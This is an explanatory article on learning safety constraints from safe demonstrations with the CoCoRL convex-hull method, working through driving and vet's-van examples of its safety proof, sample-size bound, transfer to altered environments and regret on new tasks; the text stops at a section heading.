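# Safe imitation by replaying demonstrated behaviour: what it guarantees and why it carries over poorly to new tasks

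## Safe demonstrations, unknown limits and new tasks

Learning safety constraints from demonstrations is a machine learning problem in which a program must use only examples of acceptable behaviour to work out what it may do in a task they do not cover. Driving is the usual example. Thousands of people cross a town every day, going to different addresses and differing in their taste for speed or quiet streets. Nearly all of them keep a safe distance from the car in front, stay on the road and hit nobody, but nobody has written those limits down in a form that a computer could apply. A program must infer them from records of these trips and then drive to an address where none of these people went.

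In the problem set out in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the program can rely only on the fact that every recorded driver kept within the limits. It does not have the drivers' destinations or preferences, the limits themselves, or even the number of limits. It must do as well as possible on the new errand without breaking any limit. The drivers need not have been good at reaching their own goals, since the method's safety guarantee depends only on their having been safe.

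The limits could instead be written down by hand, but people who have tried this report that it goes badly. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, listed what a motorway driver weighs up: following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. They wrote that although both of them could drive, neither could say with confidence what weights add up to "driving well". Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, ran eight sanity checks on the scoring rules in earlier self-driving research and found "near-universal flaws". Some limits also change with circumstances. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging on to a motorway, where a short gap is enough in slow, dense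 traffic but bad weather and high speed call for a long one. Other limits are so obvious that people forget to mention them. A friend who comes over to make toast needs no warning about breaking the plates, as Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) observe in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, but a kitchen robot might need one.

### The decision problem

The mathematics treats driving as a series of steps. At each step the driver is in a state (position, speed, the cars nearby) and takes an action (brake, accelerate, turn), and the environment then moves, partly by chance, to the next state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. For example, a policy might specify that the driver brakes at an amber light nine times in ten.

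A reward function defines a task by giving a score to each pair of state and action. A driving task might give a point for reaching the station and a little extra for a smooth ride. A new task is a new reward function in the same environment, such as a different destination with the same streets and traffic. Discounting makes later scores count for less. A score that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ lies between zero and one. With γ = 0.9, a point ten steps away counts for about 0.35 now. The return of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted scores. In the driving example, this is the average discounted total over many trips, including those with roadworks.

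A cost is defined like a reward but counts something that should stay low, such as one point for every step above the speed limit. A constraint sets an upper limit, or threshold, on the expected discounted total of a cost, without limiting the cost of each step. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds constraints to an ordinary Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, a starting point, a discount factor and a reward function to maximise. For example, a courier faces a CMDP when trying to deliver as many parcels as possible in a shift with at most twenty minutes of illegal parking.

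Such constraints hold on average, not on every trip. Liu and colleagues call them soft because a policy may enter a state with a very high cost as long as the chance of getting there is small enough. In Lindner and colleagues' driving simulation, the limits allowed speeding in up to a fifth of all steps and collisions in up to one step in twenty. Those limits would be unacceptable on real roads, but they illustrate that "safe" in this literature means within the thresholds in expectation.

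Return and cost become easier to handle once one looks at where a policy spends its time. The occupancy measure μ_π(s,a) is the discounted time that policy π spends on each pair of state *s* and action *a*. It resembles a timesheet on which the early hours count for more than the late ones. For an environment with finitely many states and actions, return and cost are both weighted sums over this timesheet:

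$$G_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad J_j(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,c_j(s,a)$$

Here *r* is the reward function and *c_j* is the *j*-th cost. A policy is safe if every *J_j* is at or below its threshold, and the true safe set is the set of all safe policies.

With γ = 0.9, the discounted steps of an endless drive add up to 10. Suppose a commuter's policy spends 7 of them cruising within the speed limit, 2 speeding and 1 standing at lights. If each step scores 0.5 for cruising, 0.8 for speeding and 0 for standing, the return is 7 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.8 = 5.1. If each step of speeding has a cost of 1, the total cost is 2, so the policy is safe under a threshold of 2 but unsafe under a threshold of 1.5. Liu and colleagues multiply the occupancy measure by 1 − γ to express it as shares of time, here 70, 20 and 10 per cent. The thresholds shrink by the same factor, so the same policies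 remain safe.

A town has too many states to keep a timesheet of them all, so in practice the program works with features, which are *d* numbers that describe each step, such as whether the car is above the speed limit or too close to the one ahead. The feature expectation of a policy, which Abbeel and Ng defined, is the expected discounted total of each feature. It represents a whole way of driving as one point in *d*-dimensional space. An insurer does something similar when it uses a black box in a customer's car to reduce a month of driving to totals such as minutes of speeding and hours at night.

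Lindner and colleagues assume that every cost is a weighted sum of the features. Whether a policy is safe then depends only on its feature expectation, but the program cannot calculate the answer because it does not know the weights. With finitely many states and actions, this assumption does not reduce generality, because the occupancy measure can serve as the list of features.

Behaviours can also be mixed by choosing between them at random. Suppose a commuter tosses a fair coin each morning, then takes either the ring road or the high street all the way. Over many mornings, the commuter's feature expectation is exactly halfway between those of the two routes. A biased coin moves it along the line between them. Abbeel and Ng used this method and stressed that the toss happens once, at the start, not at every step. The result is a convex combination, which is a weighted average whose weights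 are never negative and sum to one.

### Learning from an expert

Imitation learning copies the behaviour itself. Its simplest version, behaviour cloning, fits a function from recorded states to the actions the expert took in them, without learning what those actions were for. Small errors compound because one wrong action leads to a state the expert never visited, where the copy has little data to guide it and is likely to err again. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) cites a known result that the loss can grow with the square of the length of the task.

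Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, credit imitation learning with remarkable success in complex tasks, but warn that its performance is very sensitive to any mismatch between the demonstrations and the conditions the system meets later. Safety is still a "nascent topic" in the field according to *To Do or Not to Do* (2026), which finds no general agreement on what makes an imitated policy safe. The drivers in the town also face a simpler problem, because a copied policy has no input for a new destination.

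Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would have been the best available. Its appeal is that a reward function should carry over to new tasks better than copied behaviour. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes a large application, in which the program infers from people's recorded trips how they trade off time, distance, road type and other factors. The learned scores for road segments stay the same from one trip to the next, and only the location of a fixed destination term changes. On car trips worldwide, the share of suggested routes that exactly matched the driver's own rose from about 43 per cent with hand-designed scores to about 50 per cent with learned ones.

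However, the same trips fit many different reward functions, so every IRL method needs another rule to choose among them. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and Kim and colleagues note that it is often the only one that makes the expert's behaviour optimal. IRL also doesn't separate limits from goals. Each trip reflects a private destination and a set of shared rules, but IRL returns a single set of scores for both.

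Inverse constraint learning assumes the reward is known and infers the constraints the expert obeyed. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) contrasts this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an unconstrained expert was pursuing. The evidence for a constraint is that the expert passed up a higher reward. For example, if a driver in a hurry takes a longer route, something probably forbids the shorter one. If we don't know the driver is in a hurry, we can't infer this, because the driver may prefer the longer route for its scenery.

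Even when the reward is known, demonstrations may not uniquely determine the constraints. Liu and colleagues show one expert path across a map and three different forbidden regions, each of which explains the path. A learner can therefore make two kinds of mistake, which Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) compare in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. It may avoid every state and action that is missing from the demonstrations, or it may pursue high rewards through states whose safety is doubtful.

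Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, sort the existing methods into two families. Constrained inverse optimal control uses the mathematical conditions that an optimal path must satisfy, and typically requires the system's equations of motion in advance. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning can work without them, but it usually explores by trial and error and may break the limits it is meant to learn. Both use demonstrations from experts who performed their task well, and most methods in either family require knowledge of what that task was. Records of ordinary traffic seldom include this information.

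### The cautious answer and the objection to it

In 2023, Lindner and colleagues proposed Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), a method that requires no knowledge of the drivers' rewards. They published it at the AISTATS conference in May 2024. CoCoRL accepts a policy as safe only if its feature expectation is a convex combination of the demonstrations' feature expectations. Given a new reward function, it looks for the policy with the highest return among those it accepts.

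Lindner and colleagues report that a learner under such a rule can do new things, and that the learned constraints transfer safely to other tasks and even to altered environments. Their main example is a simulated crossroads. In the transfer test, every demonstration turned left or right, but the new reward function favoured going straight on. The learner drove straight on and kept within the limits, and with about 200 demonstrations its returns were high. A baseline that could only reproduce one of the demonstrated policies did much worse.

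Kim and colleagues, working on a closely related problem at the same time, called the approach "elegant" and granted its main advantage, that it does not require the expert's reward function. But they wrote that a learner that must "simply replay previous expert behavior" "cannot meaningfully generalize" and might be "extremely suboptimal on any new task". Their own method does use the experts' rewards, along with a given class of candidate constraints. The objection is one sentence in their review of related work. Liu and colleagues later repeated it in much the same words when describing CoCoRL in their survey, without testing it.

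The objection concerns the method's performance, measured by regret, and not its safety. For one reward function, regret is the best return in the true safe set minus the best return in the inferred safe set, the set of policies that the algorithm accepts. A newcomer who has seen people use only two of a town's three bridges, and so avoids the third, incurs regret on every trip where the third bridge is quickest, but none where another bridge is just as quick. Kim and colleagues expect that regret may be very large on tasks the demonstrators were not pursuing, but Lindner and colleagues present the crossroads as such a task, and their learner did well on it.

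## How the safe set is built from demonstrations and what it guarantees

CoCoRL relies on the fact that if several ways of driving all keep within a limit, any weighted average of them does too. The algorithm estimates the feature expectation of each demonstration, takes the convex hull of the resulting points (the smallest convex shape that contains them all), rewrites the hull as a list of constraints, and looks for the policy with the highest return under those constraints.

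In a simple example, a driver on a long road chooses at every step whether to speed and whether to follow the car ahead closely. Two features record these choices, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Multiplying each feature's discounted total by 1 − γ gives a share of time, so each policy becomes a point (*x*, *y*) in the unit square, where *x* is the share of time spent speeding and *y* the share spent following closely. Every point of the square is attainable, because a driver can speed with probability *x* and, independently, follow closely with probability *y* at each step.

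Three drivers provide the demonstrations. Driver O, at (0, 0), never speeds or follows closely. Driver P, at (0, 0.4), never speeds but follows closely 40 per cent of the time. Driver Q, at (0.4, 0), speeds 40 per cent of the time but keeps a proper distance. Suppose the real limits, which are hidden from the program, allow a share of up to 0.4 for each feature. The true safe set is then a square with corners at O, P, Q and (0.4, 0.4).

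### From recorded trips to constraints

The program estimates each driver's feature expectation from records of trips, because it doesn't have the drivers' policies. It adds up the discounted features for each trip, then averages the totals over many trips by the same driver. With γ = 0.9, a driver who speeds at the first, second and sixth steps of a trip has a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.59 = 2.49, or a share of about 0.25. The definition sums over an endless trip, but Abbeel and Ng note that stopping after log_γ(ε(1 − γ)) steps changes the total by at most ε. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 44 steps.

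The program also has to be told which trips belong together. Pooling trips from several safe drivers is safe, because an average of safe points is safe, but it loses information. For example, equal numbers of trips by O, P and Q would merge into the single point (0.13, 0.13). Grouping trips by outcome is dangerous. Suppose Q speeds all the way on two trips in five and never on the others. If someone grouped the fast trips separately, the program would treat (1, 0) as a safe demonstration, although it is far over the limit.

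From the estimated points, the program forms the inferred safe set:

$$\mathcal S=\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\,\mathbf f(\pi_i)\;:\;\lambda_i\ge 0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i=1\Big\}$$

Here **f**(π_*i*) is the feature expectation of the *i*-th of *k* demonstrated policies, and the λ_*i* are the weights of a convex combination. In two dimensions, the hull is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins at these points. For O, P and Q, it is a triangle with half the area of the true safe set.

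An equal mix of P and Q gives the point (0.2, 0.2), which lies on the triangle's long side. Very different policies share this point. One driver could toss a coin before each trip and behave like P or Q throughout. Another could decide at every step whether to speed and whether to follow closely, each with probability 0.2. A third could speed and follow closely at the same time in a fifth of the steps, and do neither otherwise. CoCoRL accepts all of these policies because it compares only feature expectations.

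The triangle includes very careful driving only because O demonstrated it. With P and Q alone, the hull would shrink to the line between them, and the program would reject a driver who never sped or followed closely, because the method does not assume that less speeding is safer. Even with O included, the program rejects (0.4, 0.4), which is safe under the real limits. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no set larger than the hull can be guaranteed safe.

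The program next describes the hull by its sides instead of its corners. Lindner and colleagues use Quickhull, a standard algorithm that starts from a few points and keeps extending the shape to points that lie outside it until none remain. The sides of the triangle are

$$x\ge 0,\qquad y\ge 0,\qquad x+y\le 0.4.$$

The first two inequalities hold for every policy, since the share of time spent speeding or following closely can't be negative. The third works like a constraint in a CMDP. It adds the share of steps spent speeding to the share spent following closely and limits the sum to 0.4. The real rules in the example contain no such joint limit. The inferred constraints describe the region that the demonstrations cover, and there need not be as many of them as there are real constraints.

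Listing the sides can take a lot of computation. In two dimensions, a hull around *k* points has at most *k* sides, but with ten features the hull of 200 points can have about 2.3 billion. A program can avoid listing them by storing the hull's corners instead. A policy is then acceptable if its feature expectation is a weighted average of the demonstrations' feature expectations, with no negative weights. Checking this is a linear programming problem (maximising a weighted sum under linear conditions) with one unknown per demonstration.

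### Solving the new task

Given a new reward function, the program combines it with the inferred constraints and solves the resulting CMDP. This is equivalent to finding the policy with the highest return in the inferred safe set (Lindner and colleagues, Theorem 2). So if the best policy under the real constraints is in that set, the program finds a policy that is just as good.

In a small environment, linear programming can solve the CMDP exactly, because the return and the costs are weighted sums over the occupancy measure. The unknowns are the entries of this timesheet, and a set of equations ensures that it is possible in the environment:

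$$\sum_a \mu(s',a)=\mu_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a)\quad\text{for every state }s'$$

The left side is the discounted time spent in state *s′*. On the right, μ₀(*s′*) is the probability of starting in *s′*, and the sum counts arrivals from every state, including *s′* itself, with *P* giving the probability of each move. Solving the program gives the best timesheet. The corresponding policy chooses each action in a state in proportion to the time recorded for that action there.

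In the road example, a reward for arriving early favours speeding, and the constraint *x* + *y* ≤ 0.4 limits how much the program can speed. In an environment too large for an exact solution, the program has to search by trying policies and measuring their returns and features. The safety guarantee covers the policy the search ends with, provided its true feature expectation lies in the hull. It doesn't cover the policies tried along the way, so a search on real roads could break the limits before it finished.

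### Why every policy in the hull is safe

The proof is short. By assumption, every cost is a weighted sum of the features, so *J_j*(π) = φ_*j* · **f**(π), where φ_*j* is the unknown list of weights for the *j*-th cost. Take two safe policies, π₁ and π₂, and a third policy π whose feature expectation is λ**f**(π₁) + (1 − λ)**f**(π₂), with λ between zero and one. Writing ξ_*j* for the threshold, we have

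$$J_j(\pi)=\lambda J_j(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)J_j(\pi_2)\le\lambda\xi_j+(1-\lambda)\xi_j=\xi_j.$$

The same inequality holds for every constraint, so π is safe. This is Lemma 1 of Lindner and colleagues, which establishes that the true safe set is convex in feature space. Their Theorem 1 extends it to *k* demonstrations. The cost of a policy in the hull is Σλ_*i* *J_j*(π_*i*), a weighted average of costs that are each at most ξ_*j*, so it cannot exceed ξ_*j*.

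The proof doesn't depend on knowing the limits or the drivers' rewards. The drivers' skill affects only how quickly the hull grows to cover the true safe set. The program can also build the hull without a model of the environment, because it only averages recorded trips, but it needs a model, a simulator or trials to solve the new task.

The proof requires every demonstration to be safe. Suppose a fourth driver, R = (0.8, 0), gets into the records by mistake. The hull now extends to R, and policies near that corner spend almost twice the permitted time speeding. If R exceeds a limit by *v*, a policy that gives R a weight of λ exceeds it by at most λ*v*, so the violation is small when the weight is small. But the program can give R the full weight, and would do so if the reward favoured speed.

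Theorem 1 also requires the costs to be weighted sums of the features that the program measures. Suppose that speeding and close following are each tolerable, but doing both at once is so dangerous that the real rules limit it to 5 per cent of the time. O, P and Q never do both at once. A policy that does both a fifth of the time, and neither otherwise, still has the feature expectation (0.2, 0.2), so CoCoRL accepts it, although it does both four times as often as the rules allow. Theorem 1 does not apply here, because no weighted sum of the two features counts the moments when they coincide. Adding a third feature that counts those moments would solve the problem. All three drivers score zero on it, and so does every point in their hull, so the program would still accept the morning coin toss between P and Q but reject the policy that combines the two habits.

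### Moving the hull to an altered environment

The proof does not depend on how the environment moves from one state to the next. These dynamics determine a policy's feature expectation, but they do not affect the cost of a given feature expectation. The hull therefore remains a safe region of feature space when the dynamics change, as long as the cost weights and thresholds stay the same.

Suppose traffic becomes denser. P closes up on any car in sight, so P followed closely 40 per cent of the time when the road was quiet but would now do so 70 per cent of the time. A program that stored P's policy and replayed it would break the limit. CoCoRL instead stores the point (0, 0.4). It calculates that P's policy would give (0, 0.7) in the new traffic, finds that this is outside the triangle, and searches for another policy. This requires a way to find out what each policy would do under the new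 conditions.

In a new environment, there may be no acceptable policy. If the traffic is so dense that even the most careful driver follows closely half the time, every attainable point lies outside the triangle and the inferred CMDP has no solution. This can't happen in the original environment when the feature expectations are exact, because the demonstrated policies always qualify. The guarantee also fails if a feature's danger changes. Ice can make each second of close following more dangerous, which changes the weights in the cost even if the program measures the feature as before.

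Lindner and colleagues found that the learned constraints remained safe in altered environments, including gridworlds (simple maps made of squares) and their driving simulation.

### How many trips the estimates need

So far we have treated the feature expectations as exact, but the program can only estimate them by averaging over a finite number of trips. By chance, P's recorded trips might contain more close following than is normal for P. The estimated corner of the hull would then lie beyond the real limit, and the program could choose an unsafe policy near that corner.

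Theorem 5 of Lindner and colleagues gives a number of recorded trips per demonstrated policy that is meant to keep this error small. If the number *m* satisfies the condition below, then with probability at least 1 − δ no policy in the estimated hull exceeds any threshold by more than ε:

$$m>\frac{d\,\log(nk/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)}$$

Here *d* is the number of features (2 in the road example), *n* the number of real constraints (also 2) and *k* the number of demonstrated policies (3). With a tolerance of ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, the formula for this example gives 479 trips per policy when γ = 0, meaning only the first step counts, and 4,788 when γ = 0.9.

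The second figure is too low, because the published proof omits a square in the inequality it uses. With costs between zero and one per step, the discounted cost of a trip lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, then says that the average cost over *m* trips exceeds its expected value by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2*m*ε²(1 − γ)²). There is one such average for each constraint and each demonstrated policy, *nk* in all, so the probability that any of them is too high is at most *nk* times as large. Keeping this below δ requires

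$$m\ge\frac{\log(nk/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

If no estimated corner exceeds a threshold by more than ε, no average of the corners does either, so the whole hull is safe to within ε. For γ = 0.9, the corrected formula gives 23,938 trips per policy, five times the published figure. The published formula gives enough trips only when *d* is at least 1/(1 − γ), or ten features here. Abbeel and Ng used Hoeffding's inequality to count the trips needed to match an expert's performance, and their result contains the squared factor.

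Much of the 23,938-trip requirement comes from the scale on which ε is measured. With γ = 0.9, discounted totals can reach 10, so a tolerance of 0.1 is only 1 per cent of the possible range. A tolerance of 10 per cent needs 240 trips. The number of real constraints, which the program doesn't know, has much less influence because it appears inside the logarithm. Raising it from two to a thousand increases the requirement from 23,938 to about 55,000. The tolerance matters most for rare and serious events, because an extra 1 per cent of the time may be acceptable for speeding but not for colliding. Reducing the tolerance tenfold takes a hundred times as many trips.

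The paper's appendix describes a stricter option, the guaranteed hull. The program surrounds each estimate with a region that very probably contains the true point. It then accepts only points that would be in the hull wherever the true points lay within these regions. As long as the regions do contain the true points, every policy it accepts is safe, with no allowance for small violations.

This security can remove most of the set. If a square around each of O, P and Q reaches 0.05 in every direction, the guaranteed hull is a triangle with corners at (0.05, 0.05), (0.25, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.25), a quarter of the original area. For simplicity, this ignores the fact that shares of time cannot be negative. The triangle excludes the three estimated points and the even mix of P and Q. If the squares reach 0.1 in every direction, only the point (0.1, 0.1) is left, and with larger squares the guaranteed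 hull is empty. By Hoeffding's inequality, the 0.05 squares contain the true values for all three drivers with 95 per cent confidence after about 1,100 trips each, and the 0.1 squares do so after about 275. With fewer than about 275 trips each, a program that used these squares would have no policy it could accept.

### Safe on average and safe on every trip

The guarantee of Theorem 1 holds only on average, even with perfect estimates, because the constraints hold only on average. The point Q = (0.4, 0) fits both a driver who speeds for 40 per cent of every trip and one who speeds throughout two trips in five. An average of 40 per cent means that at most half of all trips can involve speeding for 80 per cent or more of the trip, and the average alone gives no stronger limit.

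The guarantee is stronger for things that safe drivers never do. A cost cannot be negative, so if its expected total is zero, the probability of incurring it is zero. If one feature counts steps off the road, and its true expectation is zero for every demonstration, then no policy in the hull leaves the road on any trip. Recorded trips alone cannot establish that the true expectation is exactly zero. After 300 trips without an accident, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of an accident is below about 1 per cent per trip.

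Averages also leave out the order in which things happen. Suppose a vet's van leaves its depot by the west road or the north road. Both lead to the same junction, where the van continues east or south. A farm with sick cattle lies on the west road, a disinfection station on the east road and a healthy herd on the south road. Under one demonstrated policy, the van goes west and then east, so it is disinfected after visiting the sick cattle. Under the other, it goes north and then south, so it reaches the healthy herd clean. Choosing between the two policies by coin toss each morning is also safe, because the van always completes one of the demonstrated routes.

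A different policy can produce exactly the same averages. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that for any policy in a discounted problem there is a memoryless policy, one that considers only the current state, with the same occupancy measure. With finitely many states and actions, the memoryless policy is

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu(s)},$$

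where μ(*s*) is the total discounted time that the original policy spends in state *s*. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) relies on the same equivalence for constrained problems, including those with infinitely many states.

For the vet's coin toss, the formula gives a policy under which the van leaves the depot by each road with probability one half. The state at the junction does not record how the van got there, so the memoryless policy sends it east or south with equal probability, whichever road it took.

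| Route | Coin toss at the depot | Memoryless policy |
|---|---|---|
| West, then east | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| West, then south | 0 | 1/4 |
| North, then east | 0 | 1/4 |
| North, then south | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Both policies use each road on half of all mornings, so they have the same feature expectation and the same expected costs. But on a quarter of mornings the memoryless policy sends the van straight from the sick cattle to the healthy herd, which nobody demonstrated. Laroche and colleagues point out that equal occupancy measures do not imply equal distributions of whole runs. They also prove that the memoryless policy can produce every run the original policy could, and the table shows that it can produce others too.

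CoCoRL's final step can return such a policy. When a linear program finds the best timesheet, the usual way to turn it into a policy is to choose actions in each state in the proportions the timesheet gives. One of the solvers that Lindner and colleagues describe returns a stationary policy, which applies the same rule at every step and so cannot respond to the van's route unless the state records it. The coin toss that Abbeel and Ng use avoids undemonstrated runs, but it requires the ability to carry out the demonstrated policies themselves and rules out every other policy in the hull.

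Theorem 1 holds in the vet's case too. Each cost in a CMDP depends on a single state-action pair, so if the state does not record earlier visits, no cost can depend on whether the vet saw sick cattle before the healthy herd. The designer can fix this by recording in the state whether the van is contaminated and adding a feature that counts visits to the healthy herd by a contaminated van. Both demonstrated policies have a value of zero for this feature, so no policy in their hull ever makes such a visit. But to add the feature, the designer must already know that contamination matters.

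## Why a new reward function leads back to an old demonstration

After CoCoRL infers a safe set, it solves a new task by finding the policy in that set with the highest return. When the reward is a weighted sum of the measured features, at least one demonstrated policy always has that return, so CoCoRL can do no better than its best demonstration.

### The best point is a corner

Let **w** be the list of weights that the new reward function gives to the features, so that the return of a policy is **w** · **f**(π). The feature expectation of any policy in the hull is a weighted average of the demonstrations' feature expectations. Its return is therefore the same weighted average of their returns:

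$$G_r(\pi)=\mathbf w\cdot\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\,\mathbf f(\pi_i)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\,G_r(\pi_i)\le\max_i G_r(\pi_i)$$

The reward of a policy in the hull is an average of the demonstrations' rewards, so it can't be higher than the best demonstration's. The safety proof uses the same property of averages to show that no policy in the hull has a higher cost than the highest-cost demonstration.

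A drawing of the triangle around drivers O, P and Q shows the same thing. Points with equal return lie on a straight line. If you lay a ruler along one of these lines and slide it towards higher returns without turning it, the last part of the triangle it touches is either a corner or a whole side, which has a corner at each end. Every corner is a demonstration, because a hull's corners are always among the points it is drawn around.

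Some demonstrations are not corners. A fourth driver at (0.1, 0.1), for example, would lie inside the triangle and would not raise the best return on any task of this kind. Lindner and colleagues build the hull by repeatedly adding the demonstration furthest outside it, and stop when the rest are within a small distance of it.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the set of all occupancy measures in ordinary reinforcement learning as also being a convex polytope (a shape with flat sides). Its corners come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Every reward function is linear on this polytope, so an unconstrained learner can always find a best policy at a corner, whether or not anyone has behaved that way. CoCoRL searches a smaller polytope, where every corner comes from a demonstration.

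### Regret in the road example

Suppose a new task gives one point for each step of speeding, which saves time, and one point for each step of following closely, which saves fuel in the slipstream, so the weights are (1, 1). If we multiply returns by 1 − γ, as we did with the shares of time, O has a return of 0 and P and Q have 0.4 each, so the best return in the hull is 0.4. The hidden limits allow a share of 0.4 for each habit, so the best safe policy is at (0.4, 0.4), with a return of 0.8. The program gets half that return, and its regret is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

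P, Q and every point on the side between them tie on this task. The program may therefore output a policy at (0.2, 0.2), which no driver demonstrated, but that policy's return is still 0.4.

With weights of (2, 1), speeding is worth twice as much as following closely. Q now has the highest return in the hull, 0.8, while the best safe policy has a return of 1.2. The regret is again 0.4, but that is only a third of the best safe return. An equal mix of P and Q would return 0.6, less than Q alone. In general, mixing the best policy in a set with a worse one gives a worse result than using the best one alone, as Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021) point out in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*.

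On other tasks the program loses nothing:

| Weights (speeding, following closely) | Best demonstration | Best return in the hull | Best safe return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | P or Q | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| (2, 1) | Q | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| (1, 0) | Q | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | Q | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | O | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both weights are positive, the regret is 0.4 times the smaller weight. Otherwise it is zero, because one of the three drivers already demonstrated the best safe behaviour. If all directions of **w** were equally likely, three tasks in four would have no regret.

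The program can calculate its return before it solves anything, by multiplying each demonstration's feature expectation by the weights and taking the largest result, but it can't calculate its regret because the best safe return depends on the hidden limits. For the weights (1, 1), it can calculate that its return will be 0.4, but not whether the best safe return is 0.4 or 0.8.

The loss can be much larger with more features. Suppose there are ten separate habits, each with a limit of 0.4, and each demonstrator has just one of them. If a task gives one point for every habit, the best safe return is 4, but the best demonstration returns only 0.4.

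Cautious demonstrators also increase the regret. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for problems with one constraint, that if every policy that would be best without the limit breaks it, then every best safe policy uses up the limit exactly. A demonstration that stops short of the limit therefore can't be the best safe policy for such a task. If P and Q had each stopped at 0.2, the program's return for the weights (1, 1) would fall to 0.2 and its regret would rise to 0.6. Safe demonstrators are enough for the guarantee, but to get good returns on these tasks, some of them must have gone right up to the limits.

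### One demonstration

With a single demonstration, the hull is a single point, so the program has only one option whatever the new reward function is. Suppose the program has seen only P, who never speeds and follows closely 40 per cent of the time. If the new task rewards speeding, the program must still never speed, so its return is 0, although 0.4 was safely available. If the new task penalises following closely, the program must still do it exactly 40 per cent of the time, because a driver who always kept a proper distance would be outside the inferred safe set.

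If the features are the full occupancy measure, the program is even more constrained. The single point then fixes the probability of each action in every state the demonstrator reached, so the program can only reproduce the demonstrated policy.

Two demonstrations give a line of possible behaviours, three give a triangle, and *k* demonstrations give a shape with at most *k* − 1 dimensions. In a grid of 100 cells, the time spent in each cell gives 100 numbers with a fixed total, so behaviour can vary in up to 99 dimensions. Forty demonstrations cover at most 39 of these dimensions, and the program cannot vary its behaviour in the others.

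### Why half of one route can't join half of another

The hull averages whole behaviours, so it does not in general let us join the first half of one to the second half of another, as someone who knows two routes through a town usually can. In the vet's van example from the previous section, one demonstrated policy goes west past the sick cattle and then east through the disinfection station, and the other goes north and then south to the healthy herd.

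Let each feature be the discounted use of one road, with γ = 0.9, so a road used on the second leg counts as 0.9.

| Behaviour | West | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated: west, then east | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Demonstrated: north, then south | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Mixture with weight λ on the first | λ | 1 − λ | 0.9λ | 0.9(1 − λ) |
| Spliced: north, then east | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
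| Spliced: west, then south | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

No value of λ produces either spliced route. For "north, then east", the mixture matches the north road only if λ = 0 and the east road only if λ = 1.

Suppose the new task gives one point for using the north road and one for using the east road. The demonstrated routes have returns of 0.9 and 1, so every mixture of them has a return between the two. The spliced route has a return of 1.9. If the real limits allow the spliced route, the program's regret is 0.9.

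The memoryless policy in the previous section took spliced routes on half of all mornings, and CoCoRL accepted it. But an accepted policy has to use the west road exactly as often as the east road, so it must take the two spliced routes equally often. The van therefore goes west and then south, for a return of zero, as often as it takes the route with a return of 1.9.

To the vet, a van that goes north and then east is harmless because it passes through the disinfection station while clean, but one that goes west and then south is dangerous because it carries infection to the healthy herd. The program cannot tell from the two demonstrations which splice is dangerous. A limit on the combined use of the west and south roads could permit both demonstrations and forbid only the dangerous splice, but an equivalent limit on the north and east roads would forbid only the harmless one. CoCoRL rejects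 both splices as policies to follow every morning, so it avoids the dangerous one but also rules out the harmless one.

Other methods do splice stored policies together. Zahavy and colleagues describe one called generalised policy improvement, which compares all the stored policies again in every state and takes the action with the highest return, assuming that one of those policies will take over afterwards. In the vet's task, going north and continuing with the second route is worth 1, and going west and continuing with the first is worth 0.9, so the van goes north. At the junction, the east road is worth another point and the south road nothing, so the van turns east and finishes with 1.9. Zahavy and colleagues prove that this rule never does worse than picking the best stored policy for the whole task. *Successor Feature Sets* (2021) goes further, with a planning method that builds new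 policies out of existing ones at each iteration and so covers all possible policies, not just a fixed list.

Neither kind of recombination keeps CoCoRL's guarantee. If the points were on the west and south roads, generalised policy improvement would, by the same reasoning, send the van straight from the sick cattle to the healthy herd. CoCoRL's own solver can search every policy in the environment, including the spliced ones, but the constraints from the hull rule those out.

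### The gridworld experiment

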